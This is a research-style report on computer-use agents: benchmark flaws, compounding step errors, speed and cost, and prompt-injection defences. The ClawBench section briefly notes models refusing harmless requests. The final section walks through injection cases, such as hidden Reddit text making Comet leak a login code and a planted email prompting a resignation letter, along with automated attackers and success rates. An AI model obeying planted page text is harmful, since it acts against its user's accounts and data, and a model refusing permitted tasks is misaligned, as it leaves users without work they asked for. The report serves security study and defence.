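*OSWorld*, a review by the research institute Epoch AI, found that most of the tasks need fewer than ten steps, such as a click or a text entry, and take a person only a few minutes. The tasks are realistic, but they resemble small parts of an office job more than whole jobs.

Many OSWorld tasks also require little use of the screen. An agent can solve about 15 per cent of them by typing commands into a terminal, and a further 30 per cent largely by writing Python scripts. Epoch AI found models downloading extra software to edit a spreadsheet. Such shortcuts are fine for a customer who wants the spreadsheet edited, but someone else's website rarely offers them, so an agent can score well on OSWorld and still be poor at clicking through an online shop.

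Comparisons over time are also difficult because XLANG Lab keeps changing the benchmark. It altered most tasks in July 2025 and has rewritten about a tenth of the instructions since. Another tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web. These changes make a difference of two or three points between models hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to account for most of a rise of more than seventy points.

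Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10 per cent of the tasks, including wrong answer keys, very ambiguous instructions, and checks that are too strict or too lax. It says this rate is not unusual for a benchmark.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in the records of 150 runs that five benchmarks, including OSWorld, had marked as failures. Two AI models judged every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people independently judged 104 of the runs, including all those where the models disagreed.

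The failure verdict was wrong in 15.3 per cent of cases. In 10.7 per cent, the agent had completed the task but the check rejected it, and in 4.7 per cent the task was impossible. On OSWorld, 10 of 57 failure verdicts were wrong. One impossible task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The overall estimate is rough, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 22 per cent, and the human and AI judges often disagreed with one another about the difficult runs.

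Dong and colleagues did not examine runs that the benchmarks had marked as successes, so their result does not show that agents are better than their scores. The lax checks that Epoch AI found would inflate scores. Errors of both kinds matter more as agents improve, because even the most capable agent fails an impossible task. If Fable 5 failed all the faulty tasks, they would account for about ten of the fifteen points it lost. A model that scores 85 per cent on OSWorld may therefore be near the highest score possible, and researchers needed harder tasks to see further progress.

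### Tasks that take a person an hour and a half

XLANG Lab and its partners released a harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), on 26 June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 for the original.

In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim by reading a guide to the claims website, finding the right amounts among untidy receipts, matching them to an email inbox and a bank account, and getting the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. A second AI model plays the user and can answer the agent's questions using a fixed set of facts about the task.

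These tasks use copies of 31 websites that the benchmark runs on its own servers, so the layout stays the same and no site blocks the agent. Two people completed each task to confirm that it was possible. Trained annotators designed about 90 per cent of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. Research, education and creative production make up more than 40 per cent of the set, which includes video editing and engineering drawings. The tasks are therefore closer to demanding office work than to the errands that Muse or Dots might run for a consumer.

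A single pass or fail gives little information about work this long, so the tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of credit the agent earned per task.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the first tests, had a strict score of 20.6 per cent and a partial score of 54.8 per cent. Since a finished task earns full credit, these scores imply that it earned an average of 43 per cent of the credit on the tasks it did not finish. The same model completed more than 80 per cent of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified.

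The value of partly finished work depends on the task. A partly edited video still saves its owner some work, but an expense claim with the right total and a missing receipt will probably be returned, and the employee must then find out what the agent left out. For most state-changing tasks, the strict score is the more useful measure. It also separates the models more clearly. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 (49.5 against 48.9 per cent) but finished only 13.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 18.2 per cent for Opus 4.7.

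Yuan and colleagues also read the records of the runs to see what went wrong. The agents could mostly operate the programs and write code, but they failed because they lost track of what the task required. Some forgot a file format or a naming rule from the instruction. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and the approved suppliers partway through, and agents kept following the old rules. In a visa application, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. In the expense task, an agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim without checking that the fields were right.

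A few failures came from the action loop. One travel site shows an advertisement that drifts across the page. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent locates the close button in a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time the harness clicks. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11 per cent were also easy for the agents, and 44 per cent were hard.

The models still did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished between 20 and 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10 per cent of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none in that comparison finished a longer one.

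### Small errors over many steps

An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the task. The probability of finishing is then *p* to the power *n*.

Yuan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5 per cent of OSWorld-Verified tasks. Agents take about 30 steps per task on that benchmark, so solving for *p* gives a per-step success rate of about 0.994, or one failed step in 167. The table applies this and two other values of *p* to tasks of different lengths.

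| Steps in the task | Finished if *p* = 0.98 | Finished if *p* = 0.994 | Finished if *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 94% | 99% |
| 30 | 55% | 83% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 55% | 90% |
| 318 | 0.2% | 15% | 73% |

The prediction of 15 per cent for 318 steps is close to the actual result. Working one action at a time on OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps and finished 13.9 per cent of the tasks, which again gives a *p* of about 0.994. The two results come from neighbouring versions of the model, so the match is partly luck. But it suggests that the agents finished fewer tasks on the harder benchmark mainly because the tasks took ten times as many steps, with a similar error rate per step. To finish 90 per cent of tasks of this length, an agent could fail only about one step in 3,000.

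Changing the customer's delivery address at the online bookshop takes about ten steps, so the same *p* gives a success rate of 94 per cent. One request in seventeen would fail, and the customer would have to check the address every time because they would not know which one.

The value of *p* depends heavily on what counts as a step. Opus 4.8 achieved its 20.6 per cent by sending several commands at once, averaging 482 commands in 103 turns per task. Its *p* is 0.997 if each command counts as a step and 0.985 if each turn does.

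The more serious problem is the assumption that steps fail independently and that every failure is final, which does not fit the failures that Yuan and colleagues describe. A single mistake, such as missing a message about the new budget, may lead an agent to make two hundred correct clicks in service of the wrong plan. Clicking on the wrong menu may do no harm if the agent notices and goes back. The result depends on whether the agent catches the error, and the models devoted less than 7 per cent of their activity to recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

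Dong and colleagues found much the same on shorter tasks. Of the 122 failures they judged genuine, only 14 per cent began with an execution error, such as a click in the wrong place. In 30 per cent, the agent repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect. One agent clicked on "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". After the first click failed, the other 26 were almost certain to fail too, so they should not be treated as independent attempts.

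Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 office, shop-management and research tasks that an agent carries out through direct connections to 32 applications. For its *System Card* (2026), a technical report published with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had the model attempt each task three times, and 77.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 77.8 per cent chance of success, the model would have succeeded all three times on 47 per cent of the tasks and at least once on 99 per cent.

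Fable 5.1 completed 79 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks (73.1 per cent) every time, failed 20 every time, and had mixed results on nine. It therefore completed 81.5 per cent at least once. Most of its failures were on tasks it failed every time, so trying again would have helped with few of them. An agent that has handled a routine job correctly a few times will probably keep doing so, which should make agents better suited to repeated chores than to one-off requests. However, Toolathlon does not involve operating a screen, and results may vary more where pages change between attempts.

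If failures cluster in this way, more accurate clicking will help less on long tasks than the table suggests. Larger gains should come from keeping track of instructions, watching for new information and checking the result before submitting it.

### Gains since June 2026

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose within weeks of its release. The table gives results from four groups of testers. The figures from Meta and from Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, come from Steel.dev's leaderboard.

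| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Task set | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | August release, with further fixes | Anthropic |
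| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with further fixes | Anthropic |

On these figures, the best strict score doubled between June and September, partly because the test changed. XLANG Lab revised the tasks in August, and Anthropic then used further corrections to the tasks and grading scripts, some of which it had reported to the lab. Anthropic cautions that its results are not directly comparable with results on earlier releases of the test.

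A model's score depends on the test conditions. Claude Opus 5 finished 31.4 per cent of the tasks in Snorkel AI's test and 39.6 per cent in Anthropic's. Anthropic's corrections to the checks may well be justified, since Dong and colleagues found that checks often reject good work. But a company that studies its own model's failures is more likely to notice a check that is too strict than one that is too lax. Anthropic's safety filters, on the other hand, lowered Fable 5.1's score, because it scored zero on any task they interrupted.

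Comparisons under the same conditions are more reliable, and they also show progress. In Anthropic's test, Claude Fable 5 finished 36.1 per cent of the tasks and its successor, Fable 5.1, finished 41.7 per cent. Even the lower of Opus 5's two results is about 1.5 times the best score in June.

*GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent for OpenAI's next model, but only on the tasks from the August release that work without an internet connection. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2 per cent on the same tasks without Anthropic's changes, about two points lower. GPT-6 Astra was therefore not necessarily a weaker agent than Fable 5.1, despite its lower score. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements.

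The highest scores so far are on another version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives partial scores on the offline tasks: 89.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, 87.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, 83.5 for Fable 5.1, 81.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored six or seven points higher here than in their earlier tests, so about half of the apparent gain from 77.9 to 89.3 per cent comes from the change of test. The rest, nearly six points, is Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 on the same tasks.

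An agent's completion rate may be far lower than its partial score of 89.3 per cent, so a customer who sees only the partial score could easily overestimate how many tasks the agent finishes. On a benchmark of legal work with a median of 56 requirements per task, Fable 5.1 met 90.8 per cent of the requirements but satisfied all of them in only 19.1 per cent of the tasks. The two scores are usually closer on OSWorld 2.0, where each task has fewer checkpoints.

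AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, tests a related kind of work and scores it strictly. It places an agent in a simulated business with 47 applications and gives it a single instruction. The agent must find the right functions, follow the business's policies, ignore planted distractions and get every required change right. Claude Fable 5 completed 17 per cent of these tasks, Fable 5.1 completed 31.4 per cent, Fable 5.2 completed 51.4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 53.9 per cent.

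The share of AutomationBench tasks finished tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. The tasks are private, so companies cannot easily train their models on them. The agents in this test use APIs and never see a screen, yet they still failed nearly half of the tasks. This supports the view that much of the difficulty lies in managing a long job, however the agent operates the software.

### Orders and applications on live websites

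Most of these benchmarks use simulated computers and copied websites, because tests on real sites could place hundreds of real orders. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on 144 live websites, with 153 state-changing tasks that include purchases, appointments and job applications.

A person first completes each task and identifies the request that commits it, which is the message the browser sends to the site's server when the user presses the last button. When an agent attempts the task, a browser extension lets the earlier requests through but records and blocks the final one, so it never reaches the site. In the bookshop example, the extension would block the request sent by the "Save" button, and the researchers could see whether it contained 14 Mill Lane. The extension caught the final request in all 153 runs by people and did not block any ordinary page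 by mistake.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged each agent's run by comparing it with the person's run and the recorded request. It was also one of the eight models tested and ranked first, but it does not appear to have favoured itself, since it passed 33.3 per cent of its own runs and human reviewers passed 34.6 per cent. The reviewers agreed with its verdicts on 93 per cent of its own runs and 85 per cent of GPT-5.4's.

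The best agent completed one task in three. Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came second with 26.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 managed 6.5 per cent, although it had scored 75 per cent on OSWorld-Verified. Sonnet 4.6 completed 44 per cent of the daily-life tasks but only 23 per cent of the travel tasks, which companies often choose for their demonstrations. Some categories contain only a handful of tasks, so the differences between categories are uncertain.

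Only some of the failures occurred because the agent couldn't operate the page. Zhang and colleagues report that websites often blocked the agents as bots, that some models refused harmless requests because the consequences seemed serious, and that others stopped just before the final action. ClawBench counts stopping there as a failure, but commercial products are often designed to pause before placing an order so that the user can confirm it. GPT-5.4 might have completed more of the tasks with a user present to approve them.

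In other ways the benchmark is easier than ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that require a code sent to a phone, an identity document or a paid subscription, as well as payments they could not safely intercept. Many real purchases and bookings involve at least one of these.

The eight models date from early 2026 or before, and agents have improved a great deal since. Sonnet 4.6 finished 8.3 per cent of the tasks in the first tests of OSWorld 2.0, while Fable 5.1 later finished 41.7 per cent of the corrected tasks. Current models would probably complete well over a third of ClawBench. How much more they could complete is harder to predict from OSWorld, because even a more capable model cannot place an order on a site that blocks it.

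## How long do they take, and what do they cost to run?

An agent can finish a task and still not be worth using if the user could have done it faster. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, tested this in June 2025 with a grocery order, the same task OpenAI had shown in Operator's launch video with a handwritten list of five items. In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, Lee (2025) describes giving Operator a list of 16 items, using the template for his own shopping trips.

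Operator misread Lee's shopping list, including five items he had not ticked, reading the "(5)" after bananas as 15 and leaving out the Cheerios. After Lee corrected these mistakes, it opened the website of his nearest Harris Teeter supermarket without trouble and added 13 of the 16 items to the basket, omitting the pineapple, onions and pasta sauce.

A second attempt went worse. Operator lost its login partway through, and after Lee signed it back in, it wrongly reported that he would have to collect some items from the shop. Filling the basket took more than 30 minutes and several interventions. Lee ordered the same 16 items by hand in under four minutes. Two attempts at one shop are too few to show how slow Operator usually was, but the agents from Anthropic and Manus that Lee tried the same week did even worse.

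### Where the time goes

Most of the delay comes from the model. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed the parts of a single click on a virtual machine and GPT-6 Astra's performance of whole tasks. Together, these measurements show roughly how long one turn of the action loop takes.

| Part of the turn | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Performing the click | 0.15 seconds |
| Waiting for the page or program to respond | 2.1 seconds |
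| Capturing the screenshot | 0.26 seconds |
| Transferring the screenshot to the harness | 0.24 seconds |
| Sending it to the model and receiving the next commands | 12.9 seconds |

The last figure is an average for Astra at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much the model reasons in text before acting. It includes the time taken to upload the screenshot to OpenAI's servers, which the researchers did not measure separately.

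The two-second wait is there to give pages and menus time to open. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version without it, which cut the time spent handling clicks and screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But the average task took 99 seconds instead of 90. In one case the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, and asked for another 5.8 seconds later.

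Running the model on the user's own device avoids the upload, but each action is still slow. In *PastForward* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small model ran on a Galaxy S26 Ultra phone, and one action took about 11 seconds: 2.6 seconds for the model to read the screen and instructions, 6 seconds for it to generate its answer, and 2.5 seconds for the app to respond.

The cycle repeats every turn, so Astra takes roughly 15 seconds per turn. At that pace, the ten turns needed to change the delivery address at the online bookshop would take two and a half minutes, probably longer than the customer would need to do it. A task of 318 turns, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, would take about 80 minutes.

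### The slow agents of 2025

Lee's half-hour was not unusual for its time. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which the paper estimates would take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds.

Screenshots and clicks took up only 1 to 3 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the rest went on calls to large models, which planned each step and then either checked the previous one or chose between several candidate plans. The agents sent the history of all previous steps with each call, so steps late in a task could take three times as long as those at the start. If the increase is steady, a long run takes about twice as long as it would if every step were as fast as the first few.

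Abhyankar and colleagues also wrote out the shortest sequence of steps a person would need for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. They concluded that the best agents took 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, or 4.3 times if several actions on the same screen count as one step. These ratios probably overstate the extra steps in successful runs, because the score they are based on also penalises steps on failed tasks.

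Some of the extra steps came from loops. In one task, GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. It correctly planned to scroll through the list of engines, but the smaller model that turned its plans into screen coordinates kept pointing at the tab bar. That loop lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47. The average task cost $2.43, partly because GTA1 requested four candidate plans at every step.

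### Agents and people in 2026

The gap had narrowed by August 2026, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published interviews with companies that use these agents. A task that takes a person two to three minutes can take an agent eight to ten (Serafini, Amble and Zhou, 2026, *Can Agents Use a Computer Yet?*).

The fastest agents have since done better than that, at least in tests. In the study by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, averaged 90 seconds on 50 short OSWorld tasks that do not depend on live websites. The published human time for OSWorld is 112 seconds, but that is a median for all 369 original tasks, so the two figures suggest only that Astra is roughly as fast as people on short desktop tasks.

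Slow apps account for some of the time that both people and agents take to complete tasks. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers five operating systems, people needed half as many actions for the Android tasks as for the macOS ones but took longer, 207 seconds compared with 165.

The choice of model also makes a large difference to speed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, matched Astra's score on the short tasks at its highest reasoning setting but took 4.4 times as long. A company that chose its model for price could easily face the delays that Serafini and colleagues describe.

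On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are simulated times for only the tasks that work offline. The human median of 1.6 hours is not directly comparable because it covers all 108 tasks.

Aggarwal and colleagues found that Astra took only 15 minutes per task on 52 of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. There is no human median for those 52 either, but about 75 of the 108 take a skilled person more than an hour. Even if the 52 included all of the shorter tasks, at least 19 would be that long, and a person would average more than 20 minutes per task. Astra was therefore probably faster than a person, but it earned only 75 per cent of the available credit, and someone would have to finish the rest.

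### What a task costs

AI companies charge developers by the token, a small unit of the text and images that a model reads or writes. An agent reads a new screenshot at every turn and often rereads much of what came before, so its token use adds up quickly. On ClawBench's live websites, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 5.5 million tokens per task.

The table gives average costs from three studies. Zhang and colleagues report the ClawBench figures, *OSWORLD 2.0* reports those for all 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and Aggarwal and colleagues report the rest.

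| Tasks | Model | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 ClawBench tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not given | $7.51 |
| 153 ClawBench tasks | GPT-5.4 | Not given | $1.91 |
| 153 ClawBench tasks | Qwen 3.5 | Not given | $1.02 |
| All 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not given | About $72 |
| All 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks | GPT-5.5 | Not given | About $25 |
| 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | $7.39 |
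| 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 minutes | $2.91 |
| 50 short OSWorld tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 90 seconds | $0.53 |
| 50 short OSWorld tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 127 seconds | $0.11 |

Failed attempts also cost money. Sonnet 4.6 completed a third of the ClawBench tasks, so each completed task cost about $22.50, which few people would pay to have an agent make a booking or place an order. Qwen 3.5 completed fewer tasks but was far cheaper to run, and each completed task cost just under $4.

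Subscribers do not pay these prices directly, but the cost helps explain the limits on their plans. The $20 Plus plan allowed 40 messages a month to ChatGPT agent, while forty ClawBench tasks with GPT-5.4 would cost $76 at the developer price. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges developers, but a heavy user could still cost it more than the subscription brings in.

Serafini and colleagues put the cost of an agent at $6 to $8 per hour, with a range of $3 to $15, compared with about $10 for an outsourced office worker in India and $30 to $45 for one in the United States. The agent figure is a founder's estimate that Serafini and colleagues checked against token prices. a16z invests in companies that sell such agents.

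The comparison also leaves out speed. According to the same source, a task that takes a person two and a half minutes takes an agent about nine. At $7 an hour, the agent's work costs $1.05, compared with about $1.56 for the American worker and 42 cents for the Indian worker. Per task, the agent is only a third cheaper than the American, although the hourly rates suggest it is four or five times cheaper. It costs more than twice as much as the Indian worker.

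Hourly rates can also make a fast agent look expensive. On the 52 long tasks, Astra cost about $29 per hour and Gemini 3.8 Flash about $5, but Astra took less than half as long and earned more of the credit. Price per completed task is a better measure for buyers, though it leaves out the cost of checking the work.

Prices are still falling. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, does better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens. The technology site Leiphone, in *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the model uses 22 per cent fewer output tokens and that its developer price is 20 per cent lower. Together, those changes would lower the cost of a task by 38 per cent, but Leiphone puts the total saving at nearly half.

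### What makes agents faster and cheaper

Developers can save time through batching, which means letting the model send several commands in one turn. The bookshop's form shows the street and postcode fields on the same screen, so the model can fill in both in one turn instead of six. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra to one action per turn at its highest reasoning setting, its average time on the short tasks rose from 127 to 183 seconds, and its score did not change.

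Batching helps less on websites, where a click often changes the page. Abhyankar and colleagues found that it could shorten the ideal route from 13.2 steps to 4.5 for a spreadsheet task, but only from 5.8 to 4.3 for a Chrome task. Batching may also save little money. On OSWorld 2.0, it cut Claude Opus 4.8's turns from 190 to 103 per task, but the cost fell only from $76 to $72.

Reducing the model's reasoning is a less reliable way to save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, took 492 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and 268 at medium. At the low setting, it wrote less but took many more steps, for example by repeatedly trying to enter spreadsheet text with keyboard shortcuts. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash got the same score at both settings but took twice as long at medium.

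Some companies that a16z interviewed use the accessibility tree, an outline of the labelled elements on screen, instead of screenshots to reduce delay. Abhyankar and colleagues had mixed results when they gave Agent S2 both the tree and screenshots. Producing the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds. A spreadsheet task went from 14 steps to the limit of 50, but a Chrome task fell from 11 steps to 8. They tried only one task per program, but office software can have thousands of labelled elements, so the tree may well help more on simple web pages than in spreadsheets.

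Agents can also reuse earlier work. Park and colleagues built a system for phones that predicts the next screen from past runs and starts working on it while the app is still responding. If the prediction is wrong, the system discards that work. It also reuses stretches of text the model has written before, after checking that the model would write them again. On phones and other small devices, these methods made each action 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast without lowering the success rate.

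The largest savings come from running tasks without the model. Serafini and colleagues describe systems in which an agent completes a task once and the software saves its steps as ordinary code. Later runs use that code, which is faster than a person and costs very little. If the website changes and the code fails, the system calls the model again to find the problem and repair the steps, then saves the new version.

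If an agent's run costs $1.05 and the saved version works 100 times before it needs a repair at the same price, the model adds only about one cent to each run. That would greatly help an insurer that enters the same form thousands of times a month, but not a customer who changes a delivery address once every few years. Consumer agents could share saved runs between users of the same shop, but each shop would need its own saved run.

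### Waiting for an agent or leaving it to work

When a user can leave an agent to work alone, the time it takes matters less than the attention it needs. If Operator had taken 30 minutes to fill Lee's basket but required only one minute of his time, it would have saved him three minutes. But he had to stay nearby because it needed several interventions at moments he could not predict.

Serafini and colleagues make a similar case for business use, arguing that an agent can work around the clock and take on more tasks without the company hiring anyone. If an overnight job is ready by morning, it doesn't matter whether it took three minutes or ten. The same applies to an agent that watches the price of a television for weeks.

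Delay can cause errors even when nobody is waiting. *OSWORLD 2.0* notes that each turn is another chance for the screen to change before the agent acts. A login can expire, as it did in Lee's test, or the last seat on a flight can sell while the agent is filling in the passenger's name.

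## Can a web page take control of the agent?

A web page can take control of an agent if the page contains text that the model mistakes for an instruction from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or password, and only has to put the text in a page, email or file that the agent reads.

Suppose the online bookshop shows customer reviews under each book, and one reviewer adds a line telling AI assistants to put a second copy in the basket. A chatbot summarising the reviews might recommend buying two copies, and the customer would probably ignore the advice. An agent logged in to the customer's account could add the second copy itself, and if it can also pay with the stored card, it may buy both. If the agent is also signed in to the customer's email, a similar line could get it to forward private messages. The model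 makes the same mistake in each case, but the agent can act on it in the customer's name.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can label the parts, and training can teach the model to give the user's words more weight. But the labels are also tokens in that sequence, and a sentence on the page can still influence the model in the same way as a sentence from the user.

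David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In the older attack, a visitor types part of a database command into a website field, such as a search box, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Current language models have no such separation, so David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be.

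He suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", an assistant that someone without authority can trick into using its authority for them. The damage depends on how much authority the agent has. An agent with access to email, shops and a bank is a much better target than one that can only read the bookshop's public pages.

### From a Reddit comment to an email inbox

In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated such an attack on Perplexity's Comet. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a user who opens a Reddit discussion where one comment contains hidden instructions, then clicks Comet's button to summarise the page. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the agent followed the hidden instructions.

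After the user's first click, the agent acted without further input from the user. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, read the code and posted it with the address as a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply could take over the Perplexity account.

Browsers normally stop a page in one tab from reading a page in another, so a Reddit comment can't be used to read someone's inbox. The agent got around this protection because it could visit both sites with the user's logins. The user had asked only for a summary, which was one of the most common uses of Comet's agent in the study by Yang and colleagues. People who use an agent only to find and digest information can still be at risk if it can also take actions.

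Brave reported the vulnerability on 25 July. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but it was incomplete. The vulnerability appeared to be fixed in a test on 13 August, but after publishing the attack on 20 August, Brave found that Comet was still open to attacks of this kind.

Other browsers had the problem too. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed another flaw in Comet and one in Fellou, a smaller AI browser. The new attack on Comet worked through screenshots, so an agent that looks at pictures of a page instead of reading its code can be attacked too. Two days after OpenAI launched Atlas that month, Fortune (2025) reported that social media users were showing successful attacks on it. These were all demonstrations, so they don't show how many people criminals have harmed this way.

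### OpenAI's automated attacker

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI system that OpenAI built to find attacks on Atlas before criminals did. The attacking model proposes a piece of text and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the text and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks so that it learned to produce more of them.

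In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email while doing so and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. Other attacks the system found led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It did not publish success rates before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. The attacking model has one advantage over criminals because it can read reasoning that OpenAI hides from the public. Even so, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), security experts went further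 and called the risks "a feature not a bug".

### Anthropic's success rates, 2025 to 2026

Most published figures come from Anthropic. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of three AI developers and found that only Anthropic reported how often attacks succeed with and without safeguards, and how that success rate grows with repeated attempts. The table shows Anthropic's results for Claude's browser agent.

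| Date | Attacks | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker using known techniques | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Summer 2026 | Attacks from professional testers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Summer 2026 | Attacks from professional testers | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

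The August figures come from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Anthropic tested 29 kinds of attack on an agent that worked without asking for approval. In one test, Claude deleted the user's messages after reading an email, seemingly from the user's employer, with a request for a mailbox clean-up. The new safeguards stopped that attack, but 11.2 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called that "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such agents without completely reliable protection.

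In the November test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards followed 1.4 per cent of the attacks it encountered, compared with 7.6 per cent under the older safeguards. Anthropic warned that even 1 per cent was a meaningful risk.

In the next test, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 16.7 per cent of the time, even with the best safeguards of November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. This was twelve times the earlier rate because the attacks were stronger. Opus 5's rate of zero may also rise as attacks improve. However, Opus 5 is clearly harder to fool than Opus 4.5, since it followed far fewer of the same attacks even without safeguards.

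The result for Opus 5 also depends on two further checks around the model, described below. With both in place, no attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged that none could do serious harm. Anthropic's help page gives a rate of less than 0.08 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, but only against techniques already known to work.

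Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. The company's September 2026 system card reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Attacks from public contests

Tests by Gray Swan, an outside security firm, allow a comparison between AI companies. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people write prompt injections against leading models. It worked with British and American government institutes and several AI developers to turn the results into a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that had worked on more than one model. The attacks try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment. They cover 37 scenarios in which the agent writes code, uses other software through direct connections or operates a screen.

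Anthropic published results from September 2026 in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8 per cent chance against Opus 5. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2 per cent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Gray Swan ran the tests under slightly different conditions for different models. Claude had Anthropic's general safety filters switched on, while the other models ran as their makers offer them to the public. The gap is probably too wide for this difference to explain all of it.

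The rate also depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. Opus 5 had scored 2.0 per cent on an earlier version, according to The Decoder. Its rate more than doubled after the benchmark added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from Gray Swan's newer contests.

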